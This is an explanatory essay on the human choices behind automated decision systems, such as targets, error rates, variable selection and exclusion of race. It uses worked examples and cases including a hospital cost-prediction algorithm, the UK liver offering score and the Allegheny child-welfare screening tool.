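# Human choices and ethical responsibility in automated decision systems

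## Where people make the decisions in an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, decisions about people by applying rules or a trained model to data about them. Welfare agencies use such systems to pick claims to investigate, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, child protection services to screen reports of neglect, and employers and banks to sort applicants. Some systems are a page of if-then rules, and others are statistical models that analysts fitted to many past cases. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs Canadian federal departments, covers both kinds because it applies to any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

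The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers software used to make or assist a judgment. This excludes software that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation plainly requires it, but includes software that gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer then makes the decision. In the first case, the people who wrote the regulation made the judgment, while in the second, somebody made part of it between the first idea for the system and the output the officer sees. Each point in that process where a person could reasonably have chosen otherwise is a design choice. Some of these choices belong to the developer, who builds the system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it to decide about people. Sometimes one organisation is both.

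### The parts of a system

In an invented case, a benefits agency receives 1,000 applications and wants software to help find the ones that contain errors. The table covers the system from the first decision to the last.

| Part | What a person decides | Who that usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the system is for | Whether to recover overpayments, or to get every payment right, underpayments included | Ministers or senior managers |
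| Target variable: the measured outcome that the system predicts or optimises | Whether "error" means any mistake on the form or only an overpayment above some sum | The developer's analysts, with programme staff |
| Data: the past cases | Which years and offices to include | Analysts, working from records that agency staff created |
| Variables: the pieces of information about a person that the system uses | Whether age, address or past claims may count | Analysts, sometimes with lawyers |
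| Model: the formula that turns variables into a score | A short points table or a complex statistical model | Analysts |
| Risk score: a number meant to rise with the probability of the target outcome | Whether to report a percentage or a band from 1 to 10 | Analysts |
| Cut-off: the score above which staff treat a case differently | How many applications to flag | Agency managers, or the developer by default |
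| Presentation | Whether caseworkers see a number, a red label or a list of reasons | Interface designers and managers |
| Final decision | Whether to follow the recommendation or override it | A caseworker, if anyone |
| Monitoring | What to count after launch, and when to change or stop the system | An official at the deployer, if anyone |

Technical work helps least with choosing the goal. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the choices behind predictive systems, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out that people often hold conflicting goals that more data will not reconcile. Someone who rejects the goal has no reason to accept a model that serves it well. Whoever sets the goal usually also decides whom the system scores and what can happen to them afterwards. A flagged applicant might get a phone call about a missing payslip, or lose the payment until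 an investigator has time to review the case. A statistician can check whether flags fall evenly across groups without considering which of these consequences follows.

The target variable is nearly always a measurable proxy for the real goal, and the two can differ widely. The data are also incomplete. The agency knows the truth only about applications that it investigated in earlier years, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap in court and bank records. A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant, and a lender sees repayment only on loans it made. The analyst has to assume something about everyone else, either by extrapolating from the observed cases or by trusting the old decisions and assuming that, if judges released nobody of a certain type, everybody of that type would have offended. Such assumptions are convenient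 for modelling but unlikely to hold. Other choices about data have little to do with accuracy. The people who updated one pre-trial tool cited fairness when they stopped counting old missed court appearances against defendants.

The choice of variables and model can change individual results even when overall performance hardly changes. Applicant A may score higher than applicant B with one set of variables but lower with another. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe how specialists favour the methods they already know, so someone who works on combinatorial optimisation tends to see every problem as combinatorial. They also describe problems that arise between the analyst, who knows the methods, and the person who uses the system, who knows the exceptions and borderline cases from experience. Some questions go unaddressed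 because each assumes the other is responsible for them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented applications contain errors. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the target outcome is true, is then 10%. The system flags 150 applications, 60 of which contain errors. It therefore wrongly flags 90 applications, misses 40 that contain errors, and correctly leaves 810 unflagged.

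| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 wrong flags can appear in a report as three quite different percentages, depending on what the writer divides by:

- The false positive share divides by everyone in the group: 90 / 1,000 = 9%.
- The false positive rate divides by everyone who should not have been flagged: 90 / 900 = 10%.
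- The false discovery rate divides by everyone flagged: 90 / 150 = 60%.

The system also misses 100 − 60 = 40 applications with errors, or 40% of them.

An agency can truthfully announce that it wrongly flags 9% of applicants, even though a caseworker who opens a flagged file should expect it to be in order more often than not. The 9% share of all applicants is close to the 10% false positive rate here only because most applications are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 applications contained errors and the system still raised 90 wrong flags, the share would stay at 9% but the false positive rate would rise to 90 / 500 = 18%. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, rises when errors are rarer. If the system still caught 60% of errors and flagged 10% of correct applications, but in a group with only 20 errors per 1,000, it would raise 12 right flags and 98 wrong ones,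 for a false discovery rate of 98 / 110 = 89%. Two groups can therefore have the same false positive rate even though a flag is much more likely to be wrong in one than in the other.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. The system classifies 60 + 810 = 870 applications correctly, which is 87%, but software that flagged nobody would get 900 right. Still, the 150 applications the system flags contain 60 errors, while 150 chosen at random would contain about 15. Whether using the system is better than flagging nobody depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong flag does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does *w* units, flagging nobody does 100*w* units of harm and using the system does 90 + 40*w*, so the system is better only if *w* is greater than 1.5. These figures don't determine *w*, so someone has to decide how much unnecessary investigation of honest people is acceptable to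 find one more error. An agency that never discusses this still acts on some answer.

Even when people agree on a single *w*, they still assume that every mistake of one kind is equally harmful. Mitchell and colleagues note that the usual evaluations do the same. Such evaluations give a wrong flag against an applicant with savings the same weight as one against an applicant whose rent is due tomorrow.

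### How values enter the design

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made an early case that such choices carry values in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*, assign the article for the first week of a university data science course. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law, mostly through published accounts. They used "bias" only for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly. A random glitch that spoils one person's credit record is not bias by this definition, because it is not systematic. A software fault that made Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran was systematic and cost lives, but it was not bias either, because it did not treat anyone unfairly in their sense.

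"Bias in Computer Systems" opens with two airline reservation systems, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. Both ranked flights by a rule that favoured journeys with a single carrier. If a traveller flew American from Phoenix to New York and wanted to continue to London, American's onward flight would rank above a British carrier's, although changing planes was equally inconvenient. Each screen showed two to five flights, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Competing airlines took the matter to the United States Justice Department.

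Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by where it comes from. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes outside the software. For example, a loan program that marks down people from poor neighbourhoods continues the practice of redlining. Technical bias arises when designers resolve a technical constraint. Sabre and Apollo ran on small monitors, so agents saw flights in batches, and the ranking rule the designers chose determined which airlines appeared first. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time after the design is finished, when the users or their circumstances have changed. The article's example is an imagined airline reservation system that favours single-carrier journeys. This does no systematic harm to any airline while they all fly domestic routes, but if the owner later adds international airlines, the same rule puts them at a disadvantage.

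Seventeen systems picked from the literature cannot show how common bias is, and Friedman and Nissenbaum considered most of them good systems. The cases do show that bias can enter a system without anybody intending it. Bellenguez and colleagues add an example in which values are at stake even though no group suffers discrimination. A person who plans a delivery route by hand rarely finds the shortest one, and the slack leaves the driver some room to adapt. An algorithm that minimises distance finds a much shorter route and removes the slack. Drivers can end up without a proper lunch break even if nobody decided that they should, because the analysts chose distance as the objective and did not include the break.

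### Two senses of human involvement

Organisations often respond to worries about automation by saying that humans are involved. This can mean that a person reviews each decision before it takes effect, or that people shaped all the decisions at once by making choices such as the target, the data and the cut-off. The journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos means the second, wider sense when he asks organisations to disclose the human involvement behind their algorithms.

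British data protection law uses the narrow sense. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision is also significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, expressly excludes designers and builders, because they finish their work long before the system decides about any particular person and so cannot alter a specific outcome. For a review to count, the reviewer must look at the case while the result can still change, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's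 logic and limits, and have the authority to decide differently. Occasional spot checks are not enough. The guidance may change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts fully automatically, on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Whatever the courts decide about human involvement in the narrow sense,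 people were involved in the wider sense throughout, because someone had to decide how low a rating could fall before an account was deactivated.

The benefits example shows why reviewing single cases cannot replace attention to the design. A conscientious caseworker who checks all 150 flagged files can clear the 90 applicants whose forms were correct, but cannot find the 40 missed errors because those files were not flagged. If some of the 40 are people whom the agency underpays, careful review of the flagged files will not help them. Canada's directive, at least as it read before the June 2025 amendments, addressed both senses. A human had to make the final decision in high-impact cases, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat made a senior official responsible for testing the data and model for unintended bias before launch and for monitoring outcomes afterwards.

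### What a learned model leaves to people

This account may seem to overstate the part people play, because nobody writes the rule in a learned model; the training procedure finds it in the data. Official language partly supports this objection. The Government of Canada distinguishes criteria that people developed from criteria that a system developed on its own, though its directive covers both. The ICO treats a shop's list of accepted payment cards as a human decision that the software applies, but it treats a lettings platform's evaluation of a would-be tenant's history as a judgement made by the platform itself.

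The objection is right about details such as the weight that the model puts on the number of past claims. No analyst picked that weight, and the pattern may surprise the analyst as much as anyone, so not every weight reflects an intention.

Training is a search, and people choose its data and objective. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe two ways an ordinary search goes wrong. First, the data may be biased. Police data show who was arrested rather than who committed a crime, so a model fitted to them will reproduce any bias in the policing. Second, minimising average error can favour the majority. Suppose that most students hire tutors, sit an admissions test several times and report only their best score, while a minority do none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups, and a model that cannot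 fit both will fit the larger one.

In a hypothetical population of 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, training compares two rules. Rule A is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, which makes 45 + 30 = 75 mistakes. Rule B is wrong about 8% and 10%, which makes 72 + 10 = 82. Training that minimises total mistakes selects A, although A's error rate is six times as high for the minority as for the majority. If the developer instead gives the two groups equal weight, A's average error rate is 17.5% and B's is 9%, so training selects B. The developer can therefore change which rule is selected by changing one line of the instructions, even when the people, the data and the candidate rules stay the same.

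## Deciding what the system should optimise

Whoever chooses the target variable decides what counts as the best model. On screen the choice can amount to picking one column of a spreadsheet. The invented benefits agency could choose more deliberately, in five steps:

1. State the goal in words before anyone looks at the data. Managers, caseworkers and claimants can all argue about "everyone gets the right amount".
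2. List what the agency could measure. Its records might show overpayments above a certain sum, corrections in either direction, and files that a caseworker once marked as suspicious.
3. Ask for whom each measure departs from the goal. A target of overpayments ignores people whom the agency underpays. A target of suspicious files repeats whatever earlier caseworkers believed about certain claimants, and Amsterdam's label for its welfare model, "investigation worthy", is also a vaguer notion than error.
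4. Fix the time horizon. If a late payslip causes an overpayment that the next payment corrects, there is an error over 30 days and none over a year.
5. Ask whether to predict at all. If most mistakes come from one confusing question about rent, rewriting the question may help more than scoring the people who answered it.

### How one team settled its target

Teams often start from the data they have. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

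Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a good lead. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team decided that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. Then the data scientists found that few dealers told the company whom they had approved. They turned to credit scores, but the company had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges with cut-offs that varied by supplier. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team simplified the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

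The team chose the credit-score version because the company already had some data for it and because two classes are easier to model than many overlapping ranges. The choice also changed who could benefit. Under the matching version, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the credit-score version, a person with a score of 480 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past approvals, while the credit-score rule might have sent them customers they would otherwise have passed over. Passi and Barocas find it far from obvious which concern is more serious, and the team did not explicitly debate the question.

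The model still failed. Many leads had scores between 476 and 525, just above or below the 500 cutoff, and the best attempts to separate them did slightly better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team could not tell whether commercial data would help without buying it. The company halted the project two months later. Afterwards a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, an explanation that makes sense only if a good lead means a score above 500. If the project had succeeded, an auditor who received only the finished model would have seen a classifier of credit scores and had little reason to ask about dealers. This is one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

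### When cost stands in for illness

A proxy that is accurate on average can still be much less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose a health system wants to find its sickest patients and uses next year's medical costs as the target. Each chronic illness leads to $1,000 of care a year in group A but $800 in group B, whose members see doctors less often. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $4,000, to a patient in A with four illnesses and a patient in B with five. Predicted costs match actual costs in both groups, so only a separate measure of illness can reveal the problem. As Passi and Barocas note of arrest records, a distortion present in both the training and test data does not appear in performance figures.

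In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims and did not use race as a variable. Using scores and health records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, the researchers compared the health of people with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers linked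 this gap to poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treated Black patients.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed that Black patients were sicker than others with the same score. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined cost and health, which reduced this gap by 84%.

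Cost was a defensible target for an organisation that hoped to save money, which is one reason to settle the goal before choosing a target. The number of recorded conditions is a better target, but it is also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so the count may still understate illness in the same group.

These figures describe the system as it was before 2019. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that required hospitals and insurers with federal funding to look for decision tools that use variables such as race, sex or age, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Most medical tools use age or sex, so the rule applies widely. But it identifies tools by their input variables, and the cost model did not use race, so a check for race would have missed it. The tool that screens child-protection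 reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar proxy, because it predicts a child's removal from home rather than harm to the child.

### Ranking patients for a donated liver

For many donated livers in the United Kingdom, a score determines which patient gets the first offer. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the goals the health service considered for this score and points out that they would lead to different choices of patient. Allocation by need gives the liver to the sickest patient, and allocation by utility gives it to whoever would live longest with it. Allocation by benefit gives it to whoever would gain the most extra life, which favours people who would die soon without a transplant but live long with one.

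NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, chose to optimise benefit when it introduced the current scheme in March 2018. Its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results, more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score applies only to livers from brain-dead donors, and only after several priority groups have been considered, such as patients who will not live long without a transplant. Livers from donors who died when their heart stopped go to a transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient.

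A methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a difference between two estimates:

**score = estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list**

The score counts survival in days, and neither estimate can exceed five years. Two invented patients show what this cap does. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume doctors know exactly how long each would live.

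| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 10 |
| Full gain | 27 | 9 |
| Score with a five-year cap | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain three times as many years. This is because the cap counts only 2 of the younger patient's 27 extra years and 4 of the older patient's 9. If the patients' health stayed the same but the cap were ten years, the older patient would still lead, by 9 years to 7. They would tie at 9 with a 12-year cap, and the younger patient would lead by 12 to 9 with a 15-year cap.

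If both patients would survive five years after the transplant, the first half of the formula is the same for both, so the benefit score ranks them by need, meaning how soon they would die without a transplant. Modelling based on 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease from Edinburgh's transplant unit, with some synthetic data added, suggests that this is close to what happens. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25–49, although their disease was equally severe by the usual blood-test measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

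There is a reasonable case for a cap. A lifetime horizon would put most 30-year-olds ahead of most 65-year-olds, and many people would object to that too. Long-range predictions are also unreliable. NHS Blood and Transplant had little data on survival beyond two years on the list, because by then most patients have had a transplant, died or left it. Patients who receive a transplant also tend to be the sickest, so data on those still waiting make it look safer to wait than it is. The original model corrected for this by giving some patients more weight, but its estimates had wide margins of error. Even a five-year estimate therefore depends on assumptions about years that few patients spend waiting.

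Such assumptions, which most people would leave to a statistician, could greatly change how often patients with liver cancer were ranked first for a liver in simulations. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians tested 14 versions of the score on the same 1,194 registrations from 2018/19 and published the results in a companion paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). The versions differed in which past patients they used and in the baseline year, the year whose survival curve the model applied to new patients. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list. The simulation ranked them first for 5% of livers under the scheme then in force, and for between 2% and 24% across all versions. The combined number of deaths on the list and removals of patients who had become too ill varied much less, from 42 to 52.

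The working group rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers, or for more than their share of the list. The version it recommended ranked them first for 15%. By the paper's estimate, that version produced 3,886 patient-years, against 4,086 for the scheme in force, with about the same number of deaths. The group accepted this loss of about 5% in return for a more even distribution. That trade is defensible, but the formula has no term for even distribution, so the group was in effect pursuing a second goal.

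The recommended version also gave fewer livers to younger patients. In the simulation, 39% of registered patients aged 17–29 received a liver, compared with 51% in practice that year, while the share of patients aged 60–69 who received one rose from 55% to 63%. NHS Blood and Transplant explained that the cancer patients who now had more priority were older. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022.

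Defenders of the scheme point to deaths on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, several of whom helped to design or run the scheme, report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that these deaths fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant got no worse. The later figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, are less clear. The share of patients who died or became too ill within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in the yearly groups since 2018, compared with 10% to 11% before, so some years were clearly better than under the old system and at least one was no better. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the score from everything else that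 changed, including the pandemic. A score that mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die can be expected to reduce deaths on the list, but fewer deaths do not show whether the livers now add more years over whole lifetimes.

PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in early adulthood, made several requests in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). Among other changes, it asked for the algorithm to be peer reviewed and published, for a review of how it weights age, and for some account of quality of life. A formal review has since made similar recommendations. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the September 2025 draft, the reviewers recommended a score based on need, an appeals process, and an end to age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that the review was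 complete and would move into implementation. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

Changing from benefit to need would not by itself help the younger patient in the table, because that patient would live three years without a transplant and the older one would live one. The recommendation on age could matter more to younger patients like those in Edinburgh, who scored lower than older people with equally severe disease.

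### Changing the target in hiring

Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's hiring model with a different target. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator that lets anyone try this with real results from online cognitive tests. The user decides how much each of five traits matters in a good employee: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The simulator computes a weighted average for every person in the data and labels 100 people, drawn at random from the top 15%, as good employees. It then trains a model to find applicants who resemble them. The user does this twice with different weights and compares the two models.

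A simplified case with two traits shows why the results differ. Applicant P scores 90 for memory and 60 for reasoning, and applicant Q scores 60 and 85. If memory counts for 70% and reasoning for 30%, P leads by 81 to 67.5. If the weights are reversed, Q leads by 77.5 to 69. If one group of applicants tends to do better on memory and another on reasoning, reversing the weights also changes how many people from each group the company selects.

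Gala and colleagues report that different definitions often lead to major differences in the sex, age, education and nationality of the selected applicants, and in error rates between groups. They give no typical size for these differences, because the results depend on what the user enters in the simulator. Some of the difference may also come from the random draw of 100 people. Employers more often pick current staff they consider good, and the model learns to find similar applicants. That makes the target harder to see, because no one has to write down how much each trait counts, such as 70% for memory. Gala and colleagues suggest consulting several managers, or combining measures such as sales and time to promotion, and comparing the resulting models.

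### Whether to predict at all

All of these cases assume that the organisation should predict something about each person and act on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) dispute this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they examined eight consequential systems in detail, including the health-cost software and the Allegheny tool. They argue that such systems fail on accuracy, efficiency and fairness, the grounds on which developers usually defend them.

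Its most basic objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. Suppose a college can offer tutoring to one of two students. The first has an 80% risk of dropping out, which tutoring would reduce to 78%. The second has a 40% risk, which tutoring would reduce to 15%. If the college tutors the student with the higher risk score, it will choose the first and reduce the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 25, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. Its other objections are that the measurable target seldom matches the real goal, that the people a system scores differ from those in its training data, and that many life outcomes are hard to predict at all. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 teams tried to predict such outcomes from detailed data on thousands of families. The best models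 were only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

Wang and colleagues also argue that technical fixes do not eliminate unequal performance between groups, that people have little ability to contest predictions about themselves, and that people change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. They found that these objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them, so they want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system does no harm.

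The best argument for using a model is that refusing to use one does not get rid of prediction. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to guess what that person will do, and nobody can inspect the guess. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared a model with the decisions of judges in New York City. They estimated that following the model could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to about 25% with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to about 42% with no more failures to appear. These estimates come from a simulation that assumes judges would have followed the model. The comparison also measures success by the outcome the model was trained to predict, so it cannot show whether that was the right outcome to choose. But it shows that the judges' decisions were far from the best that the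 same information allowed.

The reply is strongest where someone must get a scarce resource and the organisation can measure the outcome it cares about. Donated livers come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Somebody has to receive each one, and death is easier to record than whether someone is a good employee. The score also estimates the difference a transplant makes, which answers the tutoring objection in principle. The health-cost software identified patients who would be expensive but did not estimate whether extra care would help them, so a hospital that enrolled them still had to find that out. Before commissioning a model, officials at the benefits agency could test the alternative directly by rewriting the question about rent for half of the applicants and counting the errors in each half.

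## Choosing the variables

If the benefits agency decides to predict errors, someone has to choose what information about each applicant the model may use. Analysts usually begin with whatever records the organisation holds. A statistical procedure then keeps the variables that help to predict the target, and people may remove others by hand. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since August 2016, went through all these steps, and both its developers and its critics have published enough to trace them.

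Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator, and a tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. A score of 20 places that estimate in the top 5% of the cases the developers used to build the model. The screener sees at most one score, the highest of any child in the household. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in screening decisions. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool.

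### Starting from the records at hand

The county has a large store of linked records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) lists the juvenile and adult justice systems, public welfare and behavioural health (mental health and addiction services) among the sources. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues turned such records into more than 800 variables, as they explain in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). A parent's time in the county jail, for example, could become one variable for whether the parent had ever been held there and others for how long.

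Existing data are a reasonable place to start because nobody has to fill in a form during a call, and the model applies the same weights to every family. Before the tool was introduced, a father's recent criminal record might count heavily in one case and not at all in another.

But these records describe contact with public agencies, so they contain more about some families than others. Suppose two mothers receive the same treatment for depression, one at a county clinic and the other through private insurance. Only the first mother's treatment creates a record the model can use. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raises this point about disability-related care in general.

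People can also mistake gaps in the data for decisions of principle. Version 1 left out school records because only some school districts shared them. Version 2, which Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, dropped public benefits records and most behavioural health variables because the source systems had changed how they recorded them. By the time of the audit, the version in use included diagnoses again. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, reports that the developers could not use the text of incoming referrals because it is not on the state's servers. The model there therefore lacks the caller's own account of what is wrong.

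### Letting a rule select

With hundreds of candidates, analysts rarely pick variables one at a time. For version 1, Vaithianathan and colleagues used the t-ratio, which is a variable's estimated weight divided by its standard error. A ratio near zero means that the data cannot distinguish the weight from no effect. They proceeded in two steps:

1. Fit a model to all 76,964 records, adding the variables in blocks, and drop every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6.
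2. Refit the model on 50 random samples, each 30% the size of the full data, and keep the variables with t-ratios above 2.2.

Of the 800 or so candidates, 112 survived. A footnote describes the 1.6 cut-off as "rather arbitrary", based on judgement and experiments with other levels, and another describes the 2.2 cut-off in much the same way. The second cut-off is also stricter than it looks, because standard errors are about 1.8 times as large in a 30% sample, so a variable that reaches 2.2 there would reach roughly 4 in the full data. The auditors treat the footnote as a sign that developers see such choices as purely technical and theirs to make. This reading is fair, but the auditors tested a later version with a different selection rule, so their results do not show how much either cut-off affected any family.

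That later rule was LASSO, a method that adds a penalty for the size of the weights:

**minimise: prediction error + penalty × sum of the absolute weights**

In the simplest case, where the variables are unrelated and share a scale, the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. If three weights would be 0.50, 0.12 and 0.08 without a penalty, a penalty of 0.10 leaves 0.40, 0.02 and 0, while a penalty of 0.15 leaves only the first variable in the model. The choice of penalty therefore affects which variables the model uses. The developers compared penalties by the model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random child who was later removed a higher score than a random child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to the ACLU, they chose the largest penalty whose AUC was within one standard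 error of the best. Version 2 kept 126 of 451 variables.

A rule like this makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, and it prevents an analyst from adding a variable on a hunch. But it selects variables that predict the target regardless of why they do. If caseworkers watch families with a probation record more closely and so remove more of their children, a probation record will predict removal even if those children were in no more danger than others, and the rule will keep probation as a variable.

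The resulting list is also easy to misread. When two variables carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep one and drop the other for reasons largely unrelated to their importance. Vaithianathan and colleagues similarly warned that a strong predictor may be missing from version 1 because others overlap with it, and that even researchers cannot interpret the final weights. Sometimes outsiders cannot see the list. In the county that *Better Together?* studied, the candidate variables are public, but an agreement between the county and the tool's designers keeps the selected ones undisclosed.

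### Leaving out ethnicity or sex

People can also exclude a variable because the law forbids using it, or because they think it is wrong to judge anyone by it. Such exclusions are easy to explain to the public, which sometimes asks for them. A review by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that participants in discussion groups about child welfare models wanted the models to exclude demographic factors and postcodes, though the department considers many of the groups' concerns unjustified.

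Allegheny County had decided that race could go into version 1 only if it substantively improved accuracy. In tests, including race raised the AUC from about 0.76 to 0.77. With or without race, the model put 49% of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment into the group for mandatory investigation. The developers recommended leaving race out.

Their figures also show that leaving race out of the model changed little. Black children made up 37.1% of all cases, but 56.3% of the mandatory group when the model included race and 51.4% when it did not. About three quarters of their over-representation remained. Vaithianathan and colleagues expected this and gave criminal justice history as an example of a variable so closely linked to race that race would still be a factor. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists race among the tool's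 inputs, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say that race is not an input, though information linked to race is.

Weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose that two groups are the same size and that each of 15 variables, taken alone, would let someone guess a person's group correctly 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of the 15 guesses is right about 95% of the time. Real variables overlap, so the gain is smaller, but a model with more than a hundred of them can reconstruct much of the information its developers removed. It does this whenever group membership helps to predict the target, even if no one intends it.

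Excluding ethnicity can hurt the group that the exclusion is meant to protect. In the earlier example of medical costs, a bill of $4,000 meant four illnesses in group A but five in group B. If past cost is now used to predict illness, a model that leaves out the group will tend to underestimate illness in B. Including the group can correct for this, though the law may not allow it.

Testing is a stronger reason to record ethnicity, because nobody can compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to each. Allegheny County records race, so Vaithianathan and colleagues could report that version 2 had an AUC of 0.774 for children who were not Black and 0.744 for Black children. They also linked the scores to hospital records and found that a high-risk flag was associated with 1.89 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury among children who were not Black, compared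 with 1.41 times among Black children. The flag was therefore a weaker sign of injury for Black children, which an agency that did not record race would not have found.

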